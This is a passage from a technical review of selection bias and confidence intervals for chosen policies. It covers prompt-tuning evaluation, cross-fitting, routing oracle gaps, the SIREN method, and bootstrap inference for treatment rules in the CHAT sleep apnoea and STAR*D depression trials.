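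The test counts the items that the update repairs and those it breaks. If the update is no better than its parent, a changed item is a repair with probability at most one half. With 15 repairs and 5 breakages, fair coin tosses would give a result at least this good 2.1% of the time, so the company accepts the update at the 5% level. With 14 and 6, the figure is 5.8%, so it keeps the parent. Chen and Li prove that the probability of accepting an update that is no better is at most 5%, whichever parent won, whatever the sample size, and however strongly the models' errors are correlated.

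The proof requires right-or-wrong scores on independent items and a parent chosen for having the highest score. It also requires the training recipe, data and random seed of every potential update to be fixed before anyone sees the panel. Hu and Tang's loops break the last condition because they use the panel itself to pick the best of four rewrites. Chen and Li construct an example in which choosing the update that way invalidates the test. The guarantee also covers only the step from a selected parent to its update, not a loop's total gain over its first instruction, because nobody chose the first instruction for its score.

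In two prospective studies with 112 groups of models, Chen and Li found that the saving did not lead to more accurate decisions than a well-calibrated test on fresh items at the same budget. Many of the real improvements were large enough for either test to detect.

### Fresh items, split logs and cross-fitting

The most direct way to correct the overstated gain is to score the first and current instructions on items not used in the search. Hu and Tang simulated this with 64 such items, which takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses. The average bias fell from 10.8 points to zero. The typical error of a single estimate (its root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. A 95% interval from such an audit would extend about 11 points to either side, and resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred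 items. When the loop used 256 selection items, its own estimate was slightly biased but had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the unbiased audit with only 64 items.

An organisation without fresh items can use *sample splitting*, searching one part of the log and evaluating the winner on the rest. Because the second part did not influence the choice, the winner can be treated as a fixed policy when evaluated there, and the ordinary interval is valid for its value. As in the two-prompt case, splitting widens the interval and makes a poor choice more likely. The interval also applies only to the policy that won on the first part. If the organisation repeats the search on the whole log and deploys the new winner, it has no interval for that policy.

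*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost data. The analyst evaluates the policy chosen on each half of the log using the other half, then averages the two results, so every row contributes to an evaluation. However, the search may choose different policies on the two halves. The average then estimates the expected value of a policy chosen using half a log, not the value of any one policy.

An example with two equally good prompts and separate users shows how different these targets are. If both halves choose prompt A, the cross-fitted estimate is the average of A's scores on the two halves. This equals A's ordinary score on the full log, and in this case it is on average 0.80 full-log standard errors too high. If the halves disagree, each prompt is scored on the half in which it lost, and the estimate is on average 0.80 standard errors too low. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate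 is unbiased over many logs, but an analyst who sees the halves agree can't treat it as an unbiased estimate for the agreed prompt. An interval that treats the two evaluations as independent is also too short, and it contains the true value in about 92% of samples instead of 95%.

Cross-fitting is still very good at exposing gains that come from selection alone. *RAISE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a news recommender that can ask a language model to guess what a user wants, and examines for which users this is worthwhile. In data on 1,263 users, a search for a high-benefit group found one with an apparent gain of 0.0097 in ranking reward. The gain was −0.0002 when the group's rewards were estimated without its own members' data. Choosing the users with the highest observed rewards gave an apparent gain of 0.0518 even after the rewards were shuffled at random. Cross-fitting can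 also confirm real gains. Among 4,954 new users, six of eight selection policies had confidence intervals above zero when each user's reward was used to evaluate only policies trained on other users.

### How much of a routing gap is noise

The same error can occur on a larger scale in model routing. Developers often compare the best single model with an "oracle" that uses the best model for each question, and treat the difference as what a good router could gain. With five models and 240 questions, the oracle is the highest-scoring of 5^240 possible policies.

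In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of one vision-language model that differed only in the random seed. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if the chance of a correct answer was at least 10%, which here meant at least two correct answers out of 16. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy.

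To see how much of this gap chance alone would produce, they pooled the 80 answers to each problem and reassigned them at random to the five copies. This removes any real difference between the copies, but the oracle still led by 9.6 points on average. They also used eight of each copy's 16 answers per problem to choose both the copy for each problem and the best single copy, then scored both choices on the other eight. The gap fell to 2.0 points.

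The remaining gap could be real. The random-deal test did not reject pure noise (p = 0.074), but in simulations with a true gap of about 5 points it detected the gap only half the time. Cakiroglu and colleagues also found no detectable gain from any router they tried on these copies. When they trained models on different data with a stronger recipe, the models did specialise, and the tests detected it.

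### SIREN: repeated splits with an interval

The result of a single split depends on which rows happen to fall in which part. Averaging over many random splits removes most of this luck, but the splits reuse the same rows, so their results are not independent. The width of an interval computed from the spread across splits shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds splits, even though the log has not grown.

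*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which derives the uncertainty from the items instead.

1. A tuning program searches for prompts on its own training items. When it finishes, the analyst freezes a shortlist of the candidates it kept. Nothing joins the shortlist afterwards.
2. The analyst scores every shortlisted prompt on a separate pool of M items, and splits this pool at random, ten times in the main experiments, into a scoring part and a held-out part.
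3. In each split, the scores on the scoring part determine a weight for every prompt. The weights follow the *softmax* formula, in which a prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). A small τ puts almost all the weight on the top scorer, and a large τ spreads it evenly.
4. The result of the split is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out part. The final estimate is the average over splits.
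5. For each item, the analyst computes how much it moved the final estimate.

The contribution of item i in the last step is

$$\hat\psi_i=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Bigl[\hat q_r^{\top}\,\hat\Gamma^{T}_{ir}+\hat T_r^{\top}\,Dg(\hat S_r)\,\hat\Gamma^{S}_{ir}\Bigr]$$

where R is the number of splits, q̂ holds the weights, and Ŝ and T̂ hold the prompts' average scores on the scoring and held-out parts. The two Γ terms are the item's own scores minus those averages, scaled up for the size of the part, and zero if the item is not in it. The first product is the item's direct effect as a held-out item. The second is its indirect effect as a scoring item: it shifts the scores, the derivative Dg converts that shift into a change in the weights, and the new weights change the result. An interval that treats the chosen prompt as fixed leaves out this indirect effect.

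The *Gaussian multiplier bootstrap* then multiplies each item's centred contribution by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, sums the products and divides by the square root of M. Repeating this 2,000 times approximates the sampling distribution of the estimate's error without rerunning the search or the splits. For a single estimate, this gives essentially the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, computed from the standard deviation of the contributions. The bootstrap is more useful when the analyst compares several models or tuning budgets at once. In each draw, an item then gets the same multiplier for every model and budget, which preserves the correlations between the estimates. The largest error in each draw is used to determine how wide the intervals must be to hold jointly.

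Xu and colleagues prove that these intervals have the right coverage in large samples, given the finished search and the frozen shortlist. The intervals don't account for the possibility that another run of the tuning program would have produced a different shortlist. They are for the value of a randomised policy, not of the top-scoring prompt, and this policy deploys each shortlisted prompt with a probability equal to its weight.

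The proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. Softmax weights do, and in a simulation with two prompts and 500 items, coverage with them stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% whatever the gap between the prompts. Giving all the weight to the higher-scoring prompt in each split violates the requirement, and coverage was close to 95% for large gaps but fell to 89.8% for some small ones. When the gap is small, the winner changes from split to split, but the derivative of a hard choice is zero almost everywhere, so the formula omits this variation. In other simulations with softmax weights, coverage was 93.9% to 95.9% for pools of 100 to 2,000 items. Using five splits instead of one made the intervals 22% narrower, and using ten narrowed them by only another 4%.

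Trying more prompts for one system than for another distorts comparisons between them. In a further simulation, all prompts had the same true success rate, but one system used the highest-scoring of 50 prompts and the other the highest-scoring of 3. With 500 test items, the first system's score was 4.0 points too high and the second's was 1.5 points too high. The first system scored higher in 94% of trials.

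For real data, Xu and colleagues used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with two tuning programs and four budgets, giving 176 combinations of model, subject, program and budget, and evaluated shortlists of six or ten prompts on more than 1,100 items. The top prompt's score exceeded the reference value of the randomised policy by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning program, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of that value. For mathematics prompts from random search, the top score and the reference value led to the same conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

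Most of that difference arises because the randomised policy is worse than the best prompt, not because of the winner's curse. These experiments set τ to 1, which gives a prompt with a score of 0.40 only 1.1 times the weight of a prompt with 0.30, so the policy is close to drawing a prompt from the shortlist at random. When Xu and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top prompt's plain score and 0.24 for SIREN. Scoring the prompts on a pool of over a thousand items that the tuning program had never seen had already removed nearly all of the overstatement. An organisation that intends to deploy the top prompt would do better to report that prompt's score on such a pool, with one of the intervals for winners if several prompts have similar scores.

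## A sleep apnoea trial: smoothing the rule and reweighting the sample

A prompt search usually picks from a list, but rules for treating patients often contain a cut-off, such as "operate if the disease is severe enough". The cut-off can take any value, so the policy class is infinite, and the rules closest to the winning one give all but a few patients the same treatment as it does. Wu and Wang (2019), in *Resampling-based Confidence Intervals for Model-free Robust Inference on Optimal Treatment Regimes*, construct intervals for the coefficients of such a rule and for its value. Their example is the Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial (CHAT), which enrolled 464 children aged 5 to 9 with mild to moderate obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. The trial randomly assigned them to early removal of the adenoids and tonsils or to watchful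 waiting with supportive care.

### A score that moves in jumps

Wu and Wang consider *linear rules*, which recommend surgery if a weighted sum of a child's characteristics is above zero. In CHAT the sum is an intercept, plus a coefficient times the logarithm of the apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI, the number of breathing disturbances per hour of sleep), plus a coefficient for Black children. Doubling every coefficient doesn't change the recommendations, so Wu and Wang fix the AHI coefficient at plus or minus one. The other two coefficients determine the AHI cut-offs for Black children and for other children.

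Every child had a propensity of one half for either treatment, so inverse propensity weighting doubles the outcomes of the children whose treatment matches the rule and counts the others as zero:

$$V_n(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i(\beta),\qquad T_i(\beta)=2\cdot\mathbf 1\{A_i=d_\beta(x_i)\}\,Y_i$$

Here A is the treatment (1 for surgery), Y is the outcome, and d is the recommendation of the rule with coefficients β. As the cut-off moves along the AHI scale, the score stays constant until the cut-off passes a child's AHI. The score then jumps by 2Y/n, up or down depending on which treatment that child had. The score is therefore a step function of the cut-off, with 464 irregular steps.

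The highest step locates the best cut-off imprecisely. Consider an invented disease whose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 10, with a treatment whose benefit equals severity minus 5. The best cut-off is 5. A cut-off of 5 + δ leaves a share δ/10 of patients wrongly untreated, and they lose δ/2 each on average, so the value falls by δ²/20. In a sample of n patients, the measured difference between the two cut-offs depends entirely on the roughly nδ/10 patients between them. The random error in their total grows with the square root of their number, so the error in the average over all n patients is proportional to √(δ/n). For small δ this error is much larger than the true loss, and the wrong cut-off can have the higher measured value. This remains likely until the error and the loss are about equal, which happens when δ is of the order of n to the power −1/3.

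In an ordinary regression, a small change δ in a coefficient changes every patient's contribution a little, and the error in the comparison is proportional to δ/√n. Setting that equal to δ² gives the usual rate of n^(−1/2). Kim and Pollard worked out the theory of the slower, cube-root case in 1990 and attributed it to a "sharp-edge effect". Halving the error in the cut-off takes eight times as many patients at the cube-root rate, compared with four times at the usual rate.

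Multiplied by the cube root of n, the error also has an unusual distribution, behaving like the point at which a random Gaussian curve minus a parabola is highest. The naive bootstrap does not reproduce this distribution because it resamples around the observed staircase as if it were the truth. The true value is a smooth hump near its peak, while the staircase stays jagged on the relevant scale however many patients the trial enrols. The bootstrap therefore fails for the coefficients even though only one rule is best, unlike the earlier case of two tied prompts, where it failed because of a corner in the maximum.

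### Replacing the edge with a slope

Wu and Wang choose the coefficients by maximising a smoothed score instead:

$$\tilde M_n(\beta)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2A_i-1)\,K\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}\beta}{h_n}\right)Y_i$$

The product of x and β is the child's total under the rule. K rises gradually from 0 to 1 and is by default the cumulative normal distribution. The *bandwidth* h sets how gradual the rise is. With a bandwidth of 0.25, a child whose total is 0.5 counts as 98% treated, a child at 0.05 as 58% and a child at −0.05 as 42%. Moving the cut-off now changes many contributions slightly, as in a regression. The smoothing is used only to find the coefficients. The resulting rule still gives each child one treatment, and the unsmoothed formula above estimates its value.

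The bandwidth must shrink as the trial grows, within limits. For the normal K it must shrink faster than n to the power −1/5, or the smoothing shifts the coefficients by an amount comparable to their standard error. It must also shrink more slowly than n to the power −1/4, or the steps return. The bootstrap for the coefficients needs a slightly stricter lower limit, with nh⁴ growing faster than log n. Under these conditions, Wu and Wang prove that

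$$\sqrt{nh_n}\,(\hat\beta-\beta_0)\to N\!\left(0,\;Q^{-1}DQ^{-1}\right),\qquad \sqrt n\,\bigl(V_n(\hat\beta)-V(\beta_0)\bigr)\to N(0,U)$$

where β₀ holds the best coefficients, apart from the fixed one. Q measures how many patients are near the boundary and how quickly the treatment effect changes there, and D measures the size of their outcomes. Both depend on unknown densities, which is why Wu and Wang use a bootstrap for the coefficients. With the normal K, the error in the coefficients shrinks almost as fast as n to the power −2/5, so halving it takes a little under six times as many patients.

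The method needs no model of how outcomes depend on the covariates, but it makes strong assumptions. At least one covariate must be continuous and matter for the rule, and there must be a single best rule. The treatment effect must also be zero everywhere on the boundary, so the true dividing line between patients who benefit and patients who don't must be linear.

In practice, Wu and Wang set the bandwidth to n^(−1/5) times 0.9 times a measure of the spread of the totals. For 464 children, the bandwidth is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The exponent −1/5 is on the boundary of the range the theorem allows, and the theorem excludes that boundary, so the intervals for the coefficients may be slightly off centre. The value is much less sensitive to this, for a reason given below.

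### Two intervals from random weights

Wu and Wang's bootstrap gives each child a random weight, drawn independently from a positive distribution with mean one and variance one. For example, the weight can be 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2.

1. Maximise the smoothed score to find the coefficients, and compute the estimated value of the resulting rule with the unsmoothed formula.
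2. Draw a random weight for every child.
3. For the coefficients, multiply each child's term in the smoothed score by the weight, maximise again, and record how far the new coefficients are from the original ones.
4. For the value, keep the original rule, multiply each child's term T by the weight, average, and record how far the result is from the original estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 500 times in Wu and Wang's simulations.
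6. For a 95% interval, subtract the 97.5th percentile of the recorded differences from the original estimate to get the lower end, and subtract the 2.5th percentile to get the upper end.

The method repeats the search for a rule in every draw when computing intervals for the coefficients, but keeps the chosen rule fixed when computing the interval for the value. Keeping the choice fixed was a mistake in the example with sixteen prompts, but two facts make it acceptable here in large samples.

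Small errors in the best cut-off barely change the value. In the invented disease, treating everyone above 5 gains 1.25 per patient compared with treating nobody. A cut-off of 6 gives 10% of patients the wrong treatment but loses only 4% of that gain, and a cut-off of 5.5 gives 5% the wrong treatment and loses 1%. The choice of treatment makes little difference to patients near the boundary, so mistakes about them reduce the value only slightly. An error of order n to the power −1/3 in the rule therefore lowers the value by only about its square, n to the power −2/3, which is smaller than the value's standard error, of order n to the power −1/2. The smoothed estimator loses even less, of order 1/(nh), and the slight bias caused by the bandwidth also affects the value only through its square.

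The estimated values of the rival rules also share nearly all their errors, unlike those of prompts tested on separate users. Two rules with cut-offs of 5 and 5.1 treat 99% of patients identically, so a lucky sample raises both estimates by almost the same amount. Wu and Wang prove that the remaining difference is negligible compared with the standard error, provided the fitted rule converges to a single best rule. The regret, which is the gap between the optimal value and the fitted rule's value, is then negligible too, so the interval holds for both values.

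The value interval therefore hardly needs a bootstrap. In large samples, the bootstrap gives the same interval as the ordinary method for a fixed policy, with the standard error computed from the T terms.

Convergence is slow for the unsmoothed rule, despite the word "negligible". The ratio of n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/2) is n^(−1/6), which is 0.32 for 1,000 patients and still 0.1 for a million. Smoothing with a bandwidth of order n^(−1/5) reduces the corresponding ratio to n^(−0.3), or 0.13 for 1,000 patients.

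### Raw weights give the wrong variance

The variance U in the theorem is the variance of a single term T. Since half the children received the treatment that the rule recommends, U equals twice the mean square of the outcome under the rule, minus the squared value. The procedure above does not reproduce it. In each draw, the recorded difference for the value is

$$V_n^*-V_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-1)\,T_i$$

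where r is the weight. Given the data, the weights are the only random part, and each has variance one. The variance of the difference is therefore the mean of T² divided by n. The correct figure uses the mean squared deviation of T from its own average. The two differ by the squared average, so raw weights give U + V² where the theorem has U. The proof in Wu and Wang asserts the limit U at this step, but the formula does not deliver it.

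The error makes the interval too wide, by at most 41% for this estimator, because U is at least as large as V². The excess is close to that maximum for an outcome such as a cognitive test score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. U is then 10,450 and the raw weights give 20,450, which widens the interval by 40%.

Dividing each draw's weights by their average fixes this. The estimate in each draw is then the sum of the weighted terms divided by the sum of the weights, so adding a constant to every T no longer affects the spread, and the variance converges to U.

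Wu and Wang's software does not appear to do this. The formula in its manual, *Package ‘DTRKernSmooth’* (Wu and Wang, 2023), multiplies the terms by raw weights and never divides by their average. The source code in *R/Functions.R* draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean one and variance one, then passes them unchanged to a compiled routine. Unless that routine rescales them, the error can be much larger in the package than in the article. By default, the package uses a doubly robust estimate that predicts each outcome with its treatment group's average. For the cognitive test score, this reduces the true variance per child from 10,450 to about 450, but raw weights still add V², which is 10,000. The interval would be nearly five times as wide as it should be. A user can avoid the problem by subtracting the overall average from all outcomes beforehand and adding it back to both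 ends of the interval.

Normally distributed weights are also negative 16% of the time, although the theorems assume positive ones. This does no harm when estimating the value, because only the mean and variance of the weights matter there. For the coefficients, a negative weight makes the refitted rule favour the treatment that did worse for that child, and the published theory doesn't cover this.

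### How the method did in simulations

Wu and Wang simulated trials of 300, 500 and 1,000 patients, with 1,000 trials of each size. In their first two settings the treatment effect is a linear function of normally distributed covariates, and a single rule is best. The optimal value is 1.14 in the first setting and 0.93 in the second, compared with −0.47 and −0.29 under random treatment. The table gives the average error of the estimated value relative to the optimal value, with the standard deviation of the estimate in brackets.

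| Patients | Setting 1, smoothed | Setting 1, unsmoothed | Setting 2, smoothed | Setting 2, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.02 (0.17) | 0.06 (0.17) | −0.01 (0.15) | 0.07 (0.15) |
| 500 | 0.00 (0.13) | 0.05 (0.13) | −0.01 (0.11) | 0.05 (0.11) |
| 1,000 | −0.01 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.09) | −0.01 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.08) |

The unsmoothed rule is chosen to have the highest score on the data, so that score tends to overstate its true value (the winner's curse). The overstatement roughly halves between 300 and 1,000 patients, as a rate of n to the power −2/3 predicts, but it barely shrinks relative to the standard error, staying between a third and a half of it. With a bias of that size, a 95% lower bound would exceed the optimal value in about one trial in ten. The smoothed rule has almost no bias because it is not fitted to individual steps in the score.

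Smoothing also stabilised the coefficients. With 300 patients in the first setting, the intercept's standard deviation was 0.30 with smoothing and 1.45 without. The unsmoothed rule still recommended the right treatment for 97% of patients, compared with 99% for the smoothed one. Each smoothed fit took 0.002 seconds, and each unsmoothed fit about 4 seconds.

Many analysts also avoid the staircase by using a standard classification method, which replaces the jump with a convenient curve such as the hinge or logistic loss. These curves don't sharpen as the sample grows, so they can lead to the wrong linear rule even with unlimited data. In the first setting, with 500 patients in the trial, the rule fitted with hinge loss recommended the best treatment for 93% of patients, and the rule fitted with logistic loss did so for 95%. Neither did better with 1,000 patients in the trial.

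Intervals for the coefficients contained the true coefficient in 91.0% to 95.8% of trials. To test the intervals for the value, Wu and Wang added a third, fourth and fifth setting. The third again has a single best rule. In the fourth, a quarter of patients respond equally to both treatments, and in the fifth, half do, so several rules are optimal. The last two columns below show the expected average length of the intervals with weights divided by their mean and with raw weights, calculated from the variance of T under the simulation's formulas.

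| Setting | Patients with no treatment effect | Coverage with 300, 500 and 1,000 patients | Reported length, 1,000 patients | Expected, divided weights | Expected, raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 93.0%, 93.8%, 93.6% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 2 | none | 92.6%, 94.0%, 95.4% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | none | 96.4%, 96.0%, 97.0% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 25% | 97.2%, 95.2%, 96.0% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
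| 5 | 50% | 95.4%, 94.4%, 96.0% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The reported lengths lie between the two predictions, but they follow the pattern expected with raw weights. Across all five settings and three trial sizes, they are 94% to 97% of the length predicted with raw weights. They are about 1% to 15% longer than predicted with divided weights, and the excess is greatest in the third setting, where the squared value is largest relative to U. That setting also has coverage above 95% at every trial size, as one would expect from intervals that are too wide. The article does not explain why the lengths are about 5% shorter than the raw-weight prediction.

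Coverage in the two settings with ties is better than the theory guarantees, because the theorems assume a single best rule. This is only weak evidence that ties do no harm, since a two-sided interval can have the right coverage while its lower bound fails too often, as with two equal prompts. In the fifth setting, the treatments work equally well for half of the patients, and giving those patients whichever treatment looked better would raise the score by about a third of a standard error on average. A two-sided interval that is slightly too wide can still have the right coverage despite that increase, but a lower bound is more likely to fail, and Wu and Wang don't report one-sided coverage. The theory for ties needs a different construction, which researchers have applied to a trial of depression treatments.

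The method also worked in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, where the value intervals had coverage of 93.6% to 96.0%. For records without random assignment, Wu and Wang replace the treatment probability of one-half with estimated propensities. The estimates were accurate in a simulation with a correct propensity model, but Wu and Wang prove nothing about intervals in that case, and hidden confounders would invalidate them.

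### What the trial showed

The outcome in the CHAT analysis is a composite score for which lower is better. It is the logarithm of the AHI at seven months divided by the logarithm of the AHI at the start, plus a penalty for adverse events. The average score was 0.288 under the trial's random treatment and is estimated at 0.063 under the fitted rule, with a 95% interval from −0.126 to 0.260. Using raw weights makes no practical difference here, because the squared estimate is only 0.004, while the length of the interval implies a variance of about 4.5 per child.

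That variance is large for a score that averages 0.288, and it corresponds to a typical outcome of about 1.5 in size. The score's definition may be part of the reason. If a child starts with an AHI near 1, its logarithm is close to zero, which can make the ratio enormous. The theorems, however, assume that outcomes have thin tails.

The fitted rule recommends surgery when 0.39 + log(AHI) is above zero, with 0.56 added to the sum for Black children. The confidence intervals are 0.22 to 0.65 for the intercept and 0.34 to 0.97 for the race coefficient. Wu and Wang conclude that waiting is reasonable for children with milder symptoms and that Black children improve more after surgery. The two coefficients may have been swapped. When Wu and Wang refitted the rule five times, leaving out a different fifth of the children each time, the intercept averaged 0.57 and the race coefficient 0.39, almost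 exactly the reverse of the main result.

The unsmoothed rule has an intercept of −0.40 and a race coefficient of −0.19, so it would require more severe apnoea before operating on a Black child. Over the five refits, its race coefficient ranged from −0.73 to 13.38, but the smoothed and unsmoothed rules still agreed on most of the children left out. The unsmoothed rule is the best-scoring rule on these data, so its estimated value of −0.034 had to look at least as good as 0.063. The gap is about one standard error, roughly twice the average in the simulations. Quite different rules may therefore be almost equally good for these children, in which case the assumption of a single best rule is doubtful at this sample size.

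Wu and Wang call the improvement significant because the whole interval lies below 0.288. However, the interval is for the value of the rule, and 0.288 is itself an estimate from the same 464 children. Whether the rule helps depends on the gain, which needs its own interval. For a baseline of random treatment, the estimated gain is the average of

$$g_i=T_i-Y_i=\begin{cases}\;\;\,Y_i & \text{if the child's treatment matched the rule}\\ -Y_i & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

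An analyst can apply the weighted bootstrap to these differences, with weights divided by their mean, or use 1.96 times their standard deviation over √n as the interval's half-width. The point estimate is 0.063 − 0.288 = −0.225. If outcomes varied about as much among the children whose treatment did not match the rule as among the others, the standard error would be about 0.07 and the interval roughly −0.36 to −0.09. This interval is shorter than the one for the value and would support the claim that the rule improves on random treatment, subject to the doubts about ties and thin tails.

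Random treatment is a weak baseline, though, because no clinic assigns surgery at random. If the rule uses the plain logarithm of AHI, it recommends surgery for every child with at least one breathing disturbance per hour, so a more relevant comparison is with operating on everyone. To estimate the gain over that policy, the analyst subtracts 2AY from T. The difference is zero for every child on whom the rule would operate, so only the few children with a very low AHI contribute to the estimate. If operating on everyone is the best rule, the true gain is zero, almost no child contributes, and the normal approximation fails.

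## Depression treatment: patients for whom two options work equally well

Wu and Wang's theory assumes that a single treatment rule is best, so it doesn't cover patients who respond equally well to both treatments. Such patients are probably common in clinical trials. Chakraborty (2015) points out in *SMART Designs and Q-learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimens* that doctors randomise patients when they are unsure which treatment is better, so large differences between the treatments are unlikely.

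One such trial is STAR*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression). According to *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, it ran from 2001 to 2007 and enrolled 4,041 outpatients with major depression at 41 American clinics. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* describes its design. All patients first took the antidepressant citalopram. Those who did not improve enough could state a preference for switching treatments or adding a second one, and the trial randomised them among four switches or three additions accordingly. Patients who still did not improve enough were randomised again.

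Two articles develop confidence intervals for multi-stage trials like this one. *Inference for optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao, 2013) gives intervals for the coefficients of the best rule. *Inference about the expected performance of a data-driven dynamic treatment regime* (Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao, 2014) gives intervals for the value of a rule chosen from the data and tests them on simulated trials. Chakraborty's STAR*D results are for coefficients, so they indicate which characteristics matter for the choice of treatment, but not how much better patients would do under the rule.

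### Working backwards from the last decision

Chakraborty reduces each decision after the initial citalopram to two options, an SSRI (the class of antidepressants that includes citalopram) or something else. The outcome is a symptom score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The analysis uses *Q-learning*, which here means fitting regressions in reverse order:

1. For the 327 patients in the second-stage analysis, regress the outcome on their characteristics, their treatments and the interactions between the second treatment and the characteristics.
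2. Use this regression to predict each patient's outcome under whichever second treatment looks better.
3. Use these predictions as the outcome in a regression for the first decision, which covers 1,260 patients.

Each regression gives a rule that recommends an SSRI if the terms involving the current treatment add up to more than zero. The two rules have seven coefficients in total, and only one has a 90% interval that excludes zero. That coefficient, for the interaction between the first treatment and the patient's preference for switching or adding, is −1.23, with an interval from −2.17 to −0.29. Even if all seven true coefficients were zero, an average of 0.7 intervals would exclude zero, so this is weak evidence of an interaction. All three intervals for the second rule include zero, so the second treatments may be equally good for many patients.

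Ties at the second decision distort the first rule through step 2. The predicted outcome under the better second treatment is the average of the two predictions plus half the absolute difference between them. Chakraborty and Moodie, in *Inference and Non-regularity*, illustrate the problem with a simpler target, the absolute value of a mean. If the true mean is zero, its estimate is as likely to be negative as positive, but the estimate's absolute value averages 0.80 standard errors too high. The predictions for tied patients are too high for the same reason. If the ties occur mainly after one of the first treatments, that treatment looks better than it is.

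### One tied group is enough

With a single decision and no restriction on the rule, the optimal value is

$$V^*=E\Bigl[\max_a Q(a,X)\Bigr]$$

where Q(a, x) is the average outcome of patients with characteristics x under treatment a. The maximum is inside the average because an unrestricted rule can choose separately for every kind of patient. With two prompts, the optimal value had a corner only if their overall success rates were equal. Here it has a corner if any group of patients is tied, even when one treatment is much better on average.

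Suppose two treatments work equally well for a share p of patients. Improving one treatment by h for these patients raises the optimal value by ph, but worsening it changes nothing, so the optimal value has a corner, as it did with the two prompts. The corner comes from how patients respond, not from the policy class, so a more flexible rule can't remove it. The optimal value had no corner for the invented disease in the apnoea section, because the treatment effect was zero only at a severity of exactly 5, which almost no patients have.

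Suppose a fraction p of the patients in an evenly randomised trial are tied, meaning that both treatments work equally well for them. Picking the treatment that looks better for this group overstates the policy's value by about 0.56√p standard errors on average, or 0.40 standard errors if half of the patients are tied. This assumes that outcomes are equally variable in all groups and have similar averages. Choosing separately in many subgroups, as in Gelman's decision tree, makes the overstatement larger.

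### Drawing fewer rows than the log holds

The ordinary bootstrap fails at a tie because the observed gap between two equal options is about as large as the noise in a resample. The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws only m of the n rows, with replacement, which makes the resamples noisier but leaves the observed gap unchanged. With 10,000 rows and resamples of 100, a gap of 1.41 full-log standard errors is only 0.14 standard errors of a resample, so the resampled winner behaves almost as it would in an exact tie. If the options truly differ, the gap eventually exceeds the noise in the resamples as m grows. The m-out-of-n bootstrap is therefore consistent in both cases if m grows without limit while m/n shrinks to zero, which *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* lists among its requirements.

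These conditions don't determine m for a particular log. Chakraborty sets

$$m=n^{\frac{1+\alpha(1-\hat p)}{1+\alpha}}$$

where p̂ is the share of patients whose estimated second-stage treatment effect does not differ significantly from zero, and α is a positive tuning constant. If p̂ is zero, m equals n and the method is the ordinary bootstrap. More apparent ties lead to smaller resamples.

The analyst chooses α with a *double bootstrap*, starting from a small value. The analyst draws full-size resamples of the log, computes an m-out-of-n interval from each, and checks whether it contains the estimate from the original log. If too few intervals do, the analyst tries a larger α. Computing one interval took Chakraborty about three minutes on a dual-core computer. The calibration is approximate because it treats the original estimates as the truth, and those estimates almost never contain an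 exact tie. Simoneau, in *chooseM*, documents a function for this in the R package DTRreg and warns that it may be unstable when many data are missing.

For the first decision in STAR*D, the resample size m was 910, compared with a full sample size n of 1,260. The method does not rescale the spread of the smaller resamples to the full sample size, so its intervals shrink with the square root of m rather than n, which makes them 18% longer than ordinary bootstrap intervals. The observed gaps become only 15% smaller relative to the resampling noise, so the extra length probably protects coverage more than the effect behind the consistency argument does. That argument applies when m is a small fraction of n, but the fraction falls extremely slowly as n grows if α is small. With α at 0.05 and every patient tied, a trial would need 10²¹ patients for m to be a tenth of n.

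Rescaling the spread would shorten the intervals but make their coverage too low near a tie. Suppose two options with independent estimates are three standard errors apart and m is a tiny fraction of n. The resamples then look as if the options were tied. The rescaled interval for the higher value extends only 1.0 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.96, and its coverage is about 83%.

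Chakraborty tested the unrescaled method on 1,000 simulated two-stage trials per setting, each with 300 patients. The table gives results on the 95% interval for the first-stage treatment coefficient. Differences between the second treatments are in standard deviations of the outcome's noise.

| Difference between the second treatments | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, m-out-of-n | Length, ordinary | Length, m-out-of-n |
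|---|---|---|---|---|
| none for anyone | 93.6% | 96.4% | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| 0.02 for everyone | 93.2% | 96.4% | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| none for half, 2 for the rest | 92.8% | 95.3% | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| 0.02 for half, 1.98 for the rest | 92.1% | 95.0% | 0.300 | 0.323 |
| none for a quarter, 2 or more for the rest | 93.3% | 93.9% | 0.320 | 0.330 |
| at least 0.5 for everyone | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.314 | 0.322 |

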